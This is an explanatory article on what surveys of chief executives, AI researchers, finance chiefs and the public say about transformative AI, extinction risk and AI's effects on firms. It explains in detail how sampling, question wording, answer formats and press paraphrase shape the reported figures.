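# What surveys of executives and AI experts show about near-term transformative AI, and why their answers disagree

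## Who is asked about the future of AI, and what are they asked?

Surveys of expert and business opinion are one of the few sources of evidence on how soon machines will match people at most work, and on what will follow. There is no established method for forecasting this, so governments, companies and journalists rely on informed people, who give very different answers. In June 2023, 42% of the chief executives who answered a poll at a Yale summit said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years (Fortune, 2023). That autumn, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about a similar outcome for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median probability they gave was 5%.

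These findings are barely comparable, even though they look like opposites. The 42% is the share of people who picked an answer, while the 5% is the median probability the researchers gave. The researchers were also considering the long run, with no ten-year deadline, and one version of their question covered the next hundred years.

Writers often use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change work and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, but survey respondents almost never see the term. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) left it out of their questionnaire for *Forecasting Transformative AI* and asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. Other surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all intellectual work at a human level, though definitions differ. The dates from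 any of these surveys tell readers little unless they know which event respondents were asked about.

### The people who answer

Chief executives of firms that use AI know what they have budgeted for it, which jobs they plan to leave unfilled, and whether last year's pilot project saved any money. AI researchers cannot look this information up, so executives are good sources on the next year or two inside their own companies. They have no special insight into what AI systems will be able to do in ten years, and they probably get much of what they believe about that from vendors, consultants and newspapers.

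The heads of firms that build AI are in a different position, although news reports call both groups "CEOs". They see models before release and decide how much computing power to buy. They also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Some of them expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. Inside knowledge doesn't seem to produce agreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

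Published AI researchers know which methods work, which ones people tried and gave up on, and how fast their own subfield has moved. Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed more of them than anyone else, acknowledge that these experts in AI research are not known to be unusually good at forecasting. The researchers also have little reason to know about non-technical factors that affect the pace of progress, such as investment and regulation.

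Economists study how long firms take to adopt a working machine and how it affects wages and output. They can be right about all of that and still misjudge what the machines will be able to do. Superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, have practice in putting numbers on uncertain events and later finding out how wrong they were. Most of that practice came from questions with answers due in months or a few years, so it is unclear how well the skill applies to questions about 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

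Members of the public know their own jobs better than outsiders do, and they know what they would accept as customers, patients and voters. Their forecasts can be much earlier than the experts'. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which 548 non-experts gave a median date of 2039 for machines that outperform people across the board, while two groups of specialists gave 2061 and 2065. But Walsh recruited his non-experts from the online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI, who are hardly representative of the general public.

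### From a list of names to a headline number

The sampling frame is the list of people from whom a pollster draws respondents, and the results can only represent the people on it. For the 2023 survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues included everyone who had published in the previous year in any of six leading AI venues. The response rate, the fraction of those invited who reply, was 15%, and 2,778 people took part. That is below the median of 26% across 199 surveys in one study they cite, but surveys with very long invitation lists usually get lower response rates than those with short ones. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't (non-response bias), and a bigger sample does not correct this.

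Surveys also differ in the form of answer they allow. The simplest form, agree or disagree, shows how many respondents hold a view but not how sure they are. Multiple choice gives respondents more room, but the pollster still decides what the options are and where the boundaries between them fall. Even answers on a well-made scale can be ambiguous. In the 2023 researcher survey, 86% said that the spread of false information by AI deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, but Grace and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether respondents meant that it was likely or that it would be disastrous.

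Other questions call for a number. Respondents may give a probability ("what is the chance that this happens?") or a year ("by when does the chance reach 50%?"). Surveys of firms tend to ask for an expected percentage change, such as in headcount or productivity over the next three years. Respondents may also estimate the share of work that machines could do. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues put this question to conference attendees, whose median answers were 21.5% of paid human tasks at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. So "40%" in a news story may be a share of respondents, a probability, a change in headcount or a share of paid human tasks, and these are easy to confuse.

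Headline timelines are easy to misread because they usually combine two halfway points, one in each respondent's own probability estimate and one among all the respondents' answers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, asking each for the year by which they saw a 50% probability of human-level machines. The median answer was 2040. "Half of experts expect it by 2040" is a poor paraphrase of this result, because half of them thought it at least as likely as not by then.

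The mean of the same answers was 2081, 41 years later than the median. A gap this large is unsurprising because the form accepted any future year up to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 moves the mean of 170 answers about seventeen years later while barely changing the median. Both figures leave out people who ticked "never" (4% for the 50% question), so both are a little too early as summaries of what everyone thought.

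The later researcher surveys use a third method. Each respondent gives three points, each a year paired with a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards certainty), so that person $i$ has a probability $F_i(t)$ that the event has happened by year $t$. They then average the curves of all $N$ people:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

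The headline date is the year in which the aggregate forecast, $\bar F(t)$, reaches 50%. The forecast averages probabilities instead of years, so extreme answers distort it less. Respondents whose curves reach 50% in 2400 or in 5000 both add almost nothing to the average for 2060.

### Expert surveys from 1972 to 2016

The earliest known poll of this sort appears in a *Nature* article by Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports the opinions of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, collected the year before. They were asked about the arrival of a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and offered the poll as a sample of subjective opinion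 until one was found. About half of those who replied called the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Michie published the dates only as a graph, so later readers have had to infer the numbers from it. Müller and Bostrom list the answers as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. Those figures add up to 62, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts sixty-three respondents, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, the middle respondent chose fifty years, which matches the median Grace gives, 2022. That median is rough because there were so few options, and anyone who thought thirty-five years had to round to twenty or fifty.

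Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the next three decades. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, handed out voting devices and asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 23 chose an answer within fifty years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said never.

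In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, including six doctoral students and a patent attorney. They asked about four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans altogether. The median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, the research group that later ran the large surveys of AI researchers. Respondents disagreed about which of the first three milestones would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide whatever it does better than people.

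Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with the 2006 Dartmouth vote. This overstates the agreement, because four in five of the Dartmouth voters had said more than fifty years or never. The two polls were taken at different events and sampled different groups. People who travel to a conference on building AGI mostly think it can be built, and AI Impacts says the attendees were probably highly selected for optimism.

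Müller and Bostrom tried to do better by surveying four groups at once, though the groups replied at very different rates. To avoid loaded terms, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They later admitted they should have defined "most".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
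| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

People quote the pooled date in the bottom row, which is the same as the AGI group's. The other three groups gave dates eight or ten years later, but the AGI attendees had just met the pollsters at an event in Oxford, and two-thirds of them replied, supplying 42% of the answers. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate, the pooled date might well have been later.

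*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which chose whom to ask by their publications. In 2016 the team wrote to every researcher they could contact who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so that people with strong views about it would have no extra reason to accept. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied, most of them academics. The survey kept the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of that happening within 45 years, or by about 2061.

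The 2040 and 2061 dates come from surveys that asked different people about different events, the later one harder. One date is also a median of individual years, while the other comes from an averaged curve, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts lost confidence. Only repeating the same questions can show whether opinion has changed. Zhang and others ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts therefore reused the 2016 wording almost unchanged in its 2022 survey, and ran a very similar survey in 2023.

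### Why executives get a different kind of survey

Surveys of chief executives have a separate history, in the study of business confidence. For decades consultancies, trade associations and economists have asked managers whether they expect sales, hiring and investment to rise, hold steady or fall, and have published the balance. If 45% expect to hire and 20% expect to cut jobs, the balance is plus 25. People watch whether it rises or falls from one quarter to the next.

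Surveys that ask managers about their own firms don't need to ask for probabilities. The managers know their firms, their individual errors partly cancel out, and ticking a box takes a few seconds, which may be all the time a busy executive will give. When these surveys began to cover AI, they mostly kept the same format. It works well enough for asking whether a company has bought AI tools or plans to hire fewer graduates, but much less well for asking about the fate of humanity. Executives can't consult company records for that question, and a ticked box doesn't show whether they think the risk is 1% or 50%. The Yale poll follows this tradition. Egan reported for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that the business school's leadership institute put the question to executives at its own event.

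Anyone with the conference proceedings can rebuild the list of researchers an ESPAI survey sampled from. But invitation-only summits usually keep their guest lists private, and consultancies their client panels, so outsiders can't tell who was missing.

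## What did chief executives mean when 42% said AI could destroy humanity?

The 42% of chief executives who said AI could destroy humanity most likely meant that this was possible within ten years. Nobody reports asking them how likely they thought it was, and that can't be calculated from the published figures.

The poll took place in June 2023 at an online summit of the Chief Executive Leadership Institute, which the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld runs. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) wrote that 200 chief executives joined. The trade magazine Chief Executive, in *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, put the whole audience at more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment.

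Egan, who got the results exclusively for CNN, reported that 119 chief executives responded. 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could happen in five. Together these two groups make up the 42%, or about 50 people. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, but Futurism noted that the names of those who saw a danger were not made public.

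CNN, Fortune and Gizmodo all reported the result without printing the survey question. This omission matters because the paraphrases differ. Egan wrote that the 42% said AI "has the potential to" destroy humanity, while Chief Executive wrote that they "expected it might", which is closer to a prediction.

The answer options, as Egan gives them, also omit later dates. An executive who thought AI might destroy humanity around 2050 had to pick a date that was too early or say "never". The "never" option combined a forecast with a statement of not being worried, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and wasn't worried might well have chosen it for the second part. The 58% may therefore include people who thought extinction was possible, just as the 42% may include people who thought it very unlikely.

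### "Not worried" and "not overstated"

Egan reports a second question, on whether talk of a potential AI catastrophe was overstated. This time 42% said it was and 58% said it was not. If the same people answered both questions, the two groups of 58% must overlap, because together they come to more than the whole room:

$$58\% + 58\% - 100\% = 16\%$$

At least 16% of the executives, or 19 people, therefore said both that they were not worried and that the danger was not overstated. Any executive who said AI could destroy humanity but also called the danger overstated adds one more person to the 19.

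The 19 may not have contradicted themselves. Some may have expected trouble, but more than ten years away. Others may have taken "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment or widespread false information. The survey came weeks after Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many others had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An executive could respect those people too much to call them alarmists and still not share their fear. Or the 19 may have rushed through the survey. Without a table showing how each person answered both questions, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

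On a third question, 87% said the opportunity in AI was not overstated. By the same arithmetic, at least 29% of the executives thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that its opportunity was not overstated. Many AI researchers hold a similar pair of views. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

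### Possible and probable

A question about what AI "has the potential to" do is a question about possibility. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance can truthfully answer yes, and so can a person who gives it 0.1% or 90%. Whether people do say yes depends on two things: the probability $p_i$ that person $i$ has in mind, and the level $\tau_i$ above which that person bothers to call something possible. The poll result is the share of people for whom the first exceeds the second:

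$$\text{share saying yes} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : p_i > \tau_i\,\}$$

Very different opinions about the risk can produce the same 42%. If the 42% all put the risk at 1% and everyone else put it at zero, the average estimate would be 0.4%. If the 42% put it at 90% instead, the average would be 38%.

Grace and colleagues did ask for probabilities. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity or do something about as bad. If a pollster counted those researchers as saying AI "could" do this, the executives' 42% would fall within the researchers' range.

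So the apparent gap between executives and researchers might come entirely from the form of the answer. The different deadlines might also hide a real disagreement. If equal shares of both groups say yes, but only the executives are thinking about the next ten years, the executives are more alarmed about the near term.

A graded scale avoids some of this problem. In September 2026 the research firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults about the danger. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze summarized this as more than half believing that AI could wipe out humanity, which is accurate but combines people who are nearly certain that AI will do so with a larger group who see a moderate risk. The Yale figures were already combined in this way when they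 were published.

### How "could" became "will"

CNN's headline kept the word "could". So did *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), but it added "fear", and executives could answer yes to a question about AI's potential without being afraid. Futurism used "might" and "could".

Other outlets changed "could" to "will". Gizmodo ran the story as *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*, and opened by claiming that 42% think AI will end humanity within the next decade. A paragraph later, the writer went back to "could". The headline in Pakistan's Express Tribune, *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023), also turned the percentage into a head count. The line below it said a "vast majority" of chief executives believed in the danger, and the first sentence said they believed AI "will" destroy humanity. Further down, the article gave the correct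 figure, 42% of 119, which is not a majority.

These changes greatly alter the meaning, because saying that something "could" happen implies only a probability above zero, while saying that it "will" happen implies near certainty. An executive who privately thought the risk was 5% therefore appeared in print as predicting that AI would destroy humanity.

Sonnenfeld had some part in this, telling CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later he and Tian complained in Fortune that commercial hype and "paralyzing societal alarmism" made the genuine uses of AI hard to see.

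### The margin of error, and why it does not apply

News reports of polls often come with a margin of error. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ people, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{119}} \approx 0.09$$

That would put the true figure between 33% and 51%. But the formula accounts only for chance error in a random sample from a larger population, and these respondents weren't chosen at random. The institute decided whom to invite, the guests decided whether to come, and 119 of them responded.

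It isn't clear what the larger population would be. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog account of the event, lists a former head of Time Warner and a retired Microsoft researcher among the prominent participants. Egan does not say whether the 119 included former chief executives.

If all 119 respondents were among the 200 chief executives who joined, the views of the other 81 are unknown. The share of the 200 seeing a danger would be 25% if all 81 would have said "never", and 66% if none would have. That range is much wider than 9 points either way, and it covers only the chief executives who joined.

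A survey at Harvard shows how much an audience's views can differ from those of AI researchers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people attending a talk by Soares about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adapted their question from the 2023 researcher survey, adding the assumption that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 10 points for a sample that size, which is too small to explain the gap. Kestin and Soares name self-selection as a likely cause, along with the changed wording and the years between the surveys.

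Sonnenfeld's guests had not signed up for an event about extinction, so self-selection is probably a milder problem in the Yale poll. What an audience has just heard can also affect its answers. The Harvard median rose to the 60–80% band after an hour of talk and questions. Egan does not report whether the executives voted before or after discussing AI.

The institute has questioned executives about technology on other occasions. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* covers an online forum for the internet's fiftieth anniversary, where most of some 200 executives wanted a fresh look at how the law treats technology companies. The institute returned to AI at the virtual summit of June 11, 2024, which Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) presented in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* as evidence of what companies were doing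 with AI. Executives know far more about how their companies use AI than about extinction. Their views on extinction may also have changed considerably since the 2023 poll, when ChatGPT had been public for little more than six months.

### Three versions of the researchers' question

The ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, comes at extinction from several directions. Each respondent gets one of three questions at random. All three ask for the chance of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods sets out the differences:

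| Version | Words that differ | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 5% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |
| With a deadline | "future AI advances" and "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances of every kind. Yet the question about losing control, in the middle row, got the higher median. Respondents saw a version chosen at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture, and people give higher probabilities to what they can picture.

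Rounding probably exaggerates the difference. People asked to estimate a small probability tend to write 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers.

The same thing may explain the most striking change in the next survey. AI Impacts questioned researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the median on the general question doubled, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. With all three versions pooled, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The researchers became somewhat more worried, but these numbers don't show that they became twice as worried.

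The means are so far above the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. In 2024, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 general question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers vary so much that few of them think the risk is 5%, even though that is the median.

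### More than extinction

The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" broadens the question beyond extinction. It would cover a future in which billions of people live comfortably but machines make every important decision and nobody can ever take the power back. A respondent who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and permanent subjection a further 4% should answer 5%. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction, and the survey can't show how much lower that probability is.

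AI Impacts chose the wider wording to include every outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone died. It concedes that respondents may have put only a small share of the probability on literal extinction, since some wrote in about other disasters. Journalists often drop the second half of the phrase. Gizmodo's headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* does this, and it also presents the median answer of a divided group as the view of researchers in general. "Destroy humanity", the phrase in reports of the Yale poll, is vaguer still, and the executives had to decide for themselves what it covered.

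Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's framing more broadly. Critics quoted there also think that far-off scenarios draw attention away from harm AI does today, such as harm to privacy and labor rights. A question about extinction does make people think about extinction. AI Impacts partly addresses this by also giving every respondent a differently built question, on how likely "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" are, and the median answer in 2023 was again 5%. Half of the respondents had also answered questions on everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up. This is good evidence that the 5% doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But both questions mention extinction and require a percentage, so neither can show how the percentage format affects the answers.

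### One in how many?

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the format of a question may greatly affect the answers. According to AI Impacts, the experimenters first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1-in-X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in another format. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

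AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its respondents meant chances as small as one in a million. Someone who believed in a chance that small and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all be misstated tiny fractions. If the answer format were inflating the estimates, one would expect long reflection to bring them down, but researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. Finally, AI Impacts knows of only one experiment in which a different format produced lower numbers, and even if others repeat the result, the lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate.

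The first of these arguments works only if people have a probability in mind before they see the question. Many probably have only a sense that the outcome is unlikely but worth mentioning, and they rely on the question for a way to express it. They can express the same sense as 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, or as one in several million after reading the odds of events like lightning strikes. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which of them moved the answers. The examples alone might have pulled answers down towards the numbers people had just read.

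The argument from reflection is stronger, and it makes the researchers' concern hard to dismiss as a product of the answer format, but it doesn't make the 5% a measurement. If a change of format can move the estimate for the same worry from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20 million, an executive at either end of that range could have honestly told the Yale pollsters that AI had the potential to destroy humanity.

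## What do executives expect AI to do to their own firms?

Most executives expect AI to change their companies, but most also expect it to have no effect on their headcount or sales per employee over the next three years. The first finding comes mainly from surveys by consultancies, which ask about priorities, confidence and agreement. The second comes from surveys by economists working with central banks, who ask how large the effect will be.

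### Four in five, and 9%

In October 2026 the audit and advisory firm KPMG published a survey of 400 chief executives of large American companies. According to the host of Marketplace's interview *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026), four in five recognized that AI would change company business models, but only 9% called current AI models transformational in their organization. Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG in the United States, attributed the gap to slow preparation. He said many companies have decades-old processes and have to clean up their data before they can build AI into their work.

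Both figures are narrower than they sound in the interview. The Greek site InfoCom, in *Οι AI agents αποδίδουν, αλλά λίγοι Αμερικανοί CEOs βλέπουν ριζικές αλλαγές* (2026), reported that four in five chief executives said they had a clear view of how AI would change their business models and strategy. That statement assumes the change will happen, so agreeing with it mostly shows how well informed a chief executive feels. The 9% who reported transformational results were describing only AI agents, systems built to carry out tasks. Another 39% reported significant improvements in efficiency or growth from agents, and 43% reported a moderate effect in particular uses. In total, 91% had seen at least a moderate effect, so a newspaper could accurately have reported either that agents were having widespread effects or that few chief executives had found them transformational.

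Neither Marketplace nor InfoCom defines "transformational". One chief executive might use the word for a call center that no longer needs a night shift, and another only for a new line of business, but neither would mean transformative AI in the sense of a second industrial revolution. Executives seem to use the word sparingly even about the future. KPMG also surveyed 110 heads of insurance companies, and 44% expected significant improvements from AI agents but only 5% expected a transformational impact, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Insurance CEOs identify agentic AI as a value driver*.

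Habertürk's *CEO'lar yapay zekaya odaklanıyor* reports that the 400 Americans belong to a worldwide sample of 1,400 chief executives, all from companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The survey therefore excludes small firms. KPMG repeats some questions every year, so its results can show change over time. People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty* reports that 79% of the worldwide sample called AI a top investment priority, up from 71% in 2025. Press accounts are less reliable about which total a percentage refers to. InfoCom writes that 65% of the Americans would put at least 10% of their capital spending into AI over the next year, while Habertürk writes that 72% worldwide would put in more than 10% of their total budgets. For a company that spends most of its money on wages, 10% of capital spending is much less than 10% of the total budget.

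About nine in ten of the American chief executives in KPMG's survey expected to employ more people within three years (International Business Times, *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI*, 2026). But Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, reports that 53% were planning reductions in some areas. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least about 43% must have said both. The two answers are consistent, since a growing company can cut its payroll clerks and still end up with more staff. A forecast of total headcount is weak evidence of AI's effect, because AI is only one of the things that make companies grow or shrink.

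KPMG did ask specifically about AI's effect on jobs in a smaller poll of 100 chief executives the previous March (KPMG, 2026). Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to increase their hiring in 2026, 9% expected it to reduce their workforce, and 36% expected no change.

### Asking how much

For *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing panels of executives, three run by central banks and the Australian one by Macquarie University. For the British panel, researchers randomly select firms with at least ten employees and telephone them to confirm who the respondent is. The British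 and American panels don't pay respondents, which Yotzov and colleagues count as an advantage, citing a study in which as many as 80% of the respondents in a paid online survey of a special group were impostors. In the British panel, 64% of the executives are finance directors and 14% are chief executives.

Yotzov and colleagues asked respondents how adopting AI had affected their firm's number of employees over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect that number over the next three. They asked the same about the volume of sales per employee, their measure of productivity. Respondents chose from five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the economists counted the smaller changes as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%.

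About nine in ten reported no effect on employment so far, and about as many reported none on productivity. (The abstract of the February version, by Yotzov and colleagues, put this at "over 80%", so both figures are in circulation.) The averages look like this:

| | Productivity, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years | Employment, past 3 years | Employment, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
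| United States | +0.24% | +2.25% | −0.09% | −1.19% |
| Britain | +0.29% | +1.86% | −0.14% | −1.36% |
| Germany | +0.24% | +0.87% | +0.07% | −0.06% |
| Australia | +0.49% | +0.92% | +0.32% | +0.05% |
| All firms | +0.29% | +1.44% | 0.00% | −0.68% |

The expected productivity gain of 1.4% is an average that few executives can have had in mind. 60% expected no effect, 25% expected a gain below 5%, and 12% expected a larger one. If the remaining 3% all expected a small fall, the sum is

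$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% - 0.03 \times 2.5\% \approx 1.45\%$$

More than half of the average expected productivity gain comes from the 12% of executives who chose the top box, which has no upper limit. An executive who thought AI would double productivity had to give the same answer as one who expected a 6% gain. If all of the 12% had meant 50%, the true average would be above 6%, but the published figures would be the same. The answers do show that at most 12% of executives expected a very large gain at their own firm within three years.

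The 1.4% expected gain also depends on how the responses are weighted. The American, British and German panels weight each firm by its workforce, so a company with 1,000 employees counts ten times as much as one with 100. The Australian panel weights every firm equally. Yotzov and colleagues then weight each country by its number of responses. The American panel brings in about 1,000 a month, while the British and German surveys each supplied roughly 2,500. The United States therefore influences the 1.4% less than either Britain or Germany does, even though it has by far the most workers. Weighting the four countries by workforce would move the expected gain closer to the American figure of 2.25% and increase the expected job loss.

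The employment forecast comes to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. It leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet, and the executives weren't asked to allow for the extra spending that higher productivity might bring. British firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

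This appears to conflict with KPMG's March poll, in which far more chief executives expected AI to increase hiring than to reduce the workforce. KPMG polled large companies, which makes the conflict greater, because the larger British firms in the NBER study expected AI to cut more jobs than the smaller ones did. Some of the conflict may come from the word "hiring". If a bank recruits fifty engineers because of AI but also leaves a hundred clerical vacancies unfilled, its chief executive can still truthfully say that AI has increased hiring.

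Estimates of the share of firms using AI differ widely between surveys. In the NBER study, the share is 69% overall and 78% in the United States. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Census Bureau figure of 18% for American businesses in December 2025 and a figure of 88% from the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's 2025 survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, according to the website AI Native Landscape. It counted an organization as a user if it used AI in at least one business function, so a single pilot project could qualify an entire multinational. The NBER study's definition is also broad, since it includes robots and machine learning for data processing as well as chatbots.

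### One executive, two answers

Suppose that an insurance broker has 200 staff, 20 of whom handle claims. The chief executive expects AI to change claims handling so thoroughly that within three years each of the 20 can deal with a quarter more cases. She expects half of that gain to show up as extra sales or unfilled vacancies, and the rest to go on checking the machine's work and giving customers more attention. The effect on the firm's sales per employee is

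$$0.10 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.25\%$$

If KPMG asks an executive at a 200-person firm whether she has a clear view of how AI will change the business model, she says yes, and she could describe it in detail. If the economists ask her how AI will affect sales per employee over the next three years, she chooses a rise of less than 5%, which they count as 2.5%. Her answers are consistent because KPMG's statement sets no minimum size for the change, and a change to one department can matter a great deal to how a firm competes while barely affecting sales per employee across the whole firm.

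Finance chiefs show the same pattern. Deloitte's *Technology Transformation Emerges as a Top Priority for CFOs in 2026* reports that 87% of CFOs expected AI to be extremely or very important to their finance department's operations in 2026. Finance directors also make up most of the British panel in the NBER study, where the majority answer on productivity was "no effect." Deloitte surveys much bigger companies (with at least $1 billion in revenue in its second-quarter survey; Deloitte, 2026), which probably explains part of the difference. But software can also be very important to a finance department without changing sales per employee.

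A gain of 1.4% over three years is nearly half a percent a year, which Yotzov and colleagues call a sizable improvement after a long period of weak productivity growth. That yearly rate falls between two well-known estimates by economists, although the measures differ. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs think generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over a decade. All three figures are far below what people usually mean by transformative AI.

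### Finance chiefs give larger numbers

The closest American comparison is the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Its panel gave 603 responses on AI between 11 November and 16 December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The researchers then added responses from members of Financial Executives International, Nasdaq and the Duke alumni network, according to Duke's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*. These additions make the results harder to interpret, because people who belong to a professional association or keep in touch with their business school may not be typical CFOs.

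AI Native Landscape gives the main figures, from 748 responses. The finance chiefs reported that AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. A second measure, based on revenue, gave only 0.6% for 2025 and 1.9% for 2026. One likely reason for the gap is that executives asked directly about productivity think of hours saved, which don't raise revenue until somebody uses them to make or sell something.

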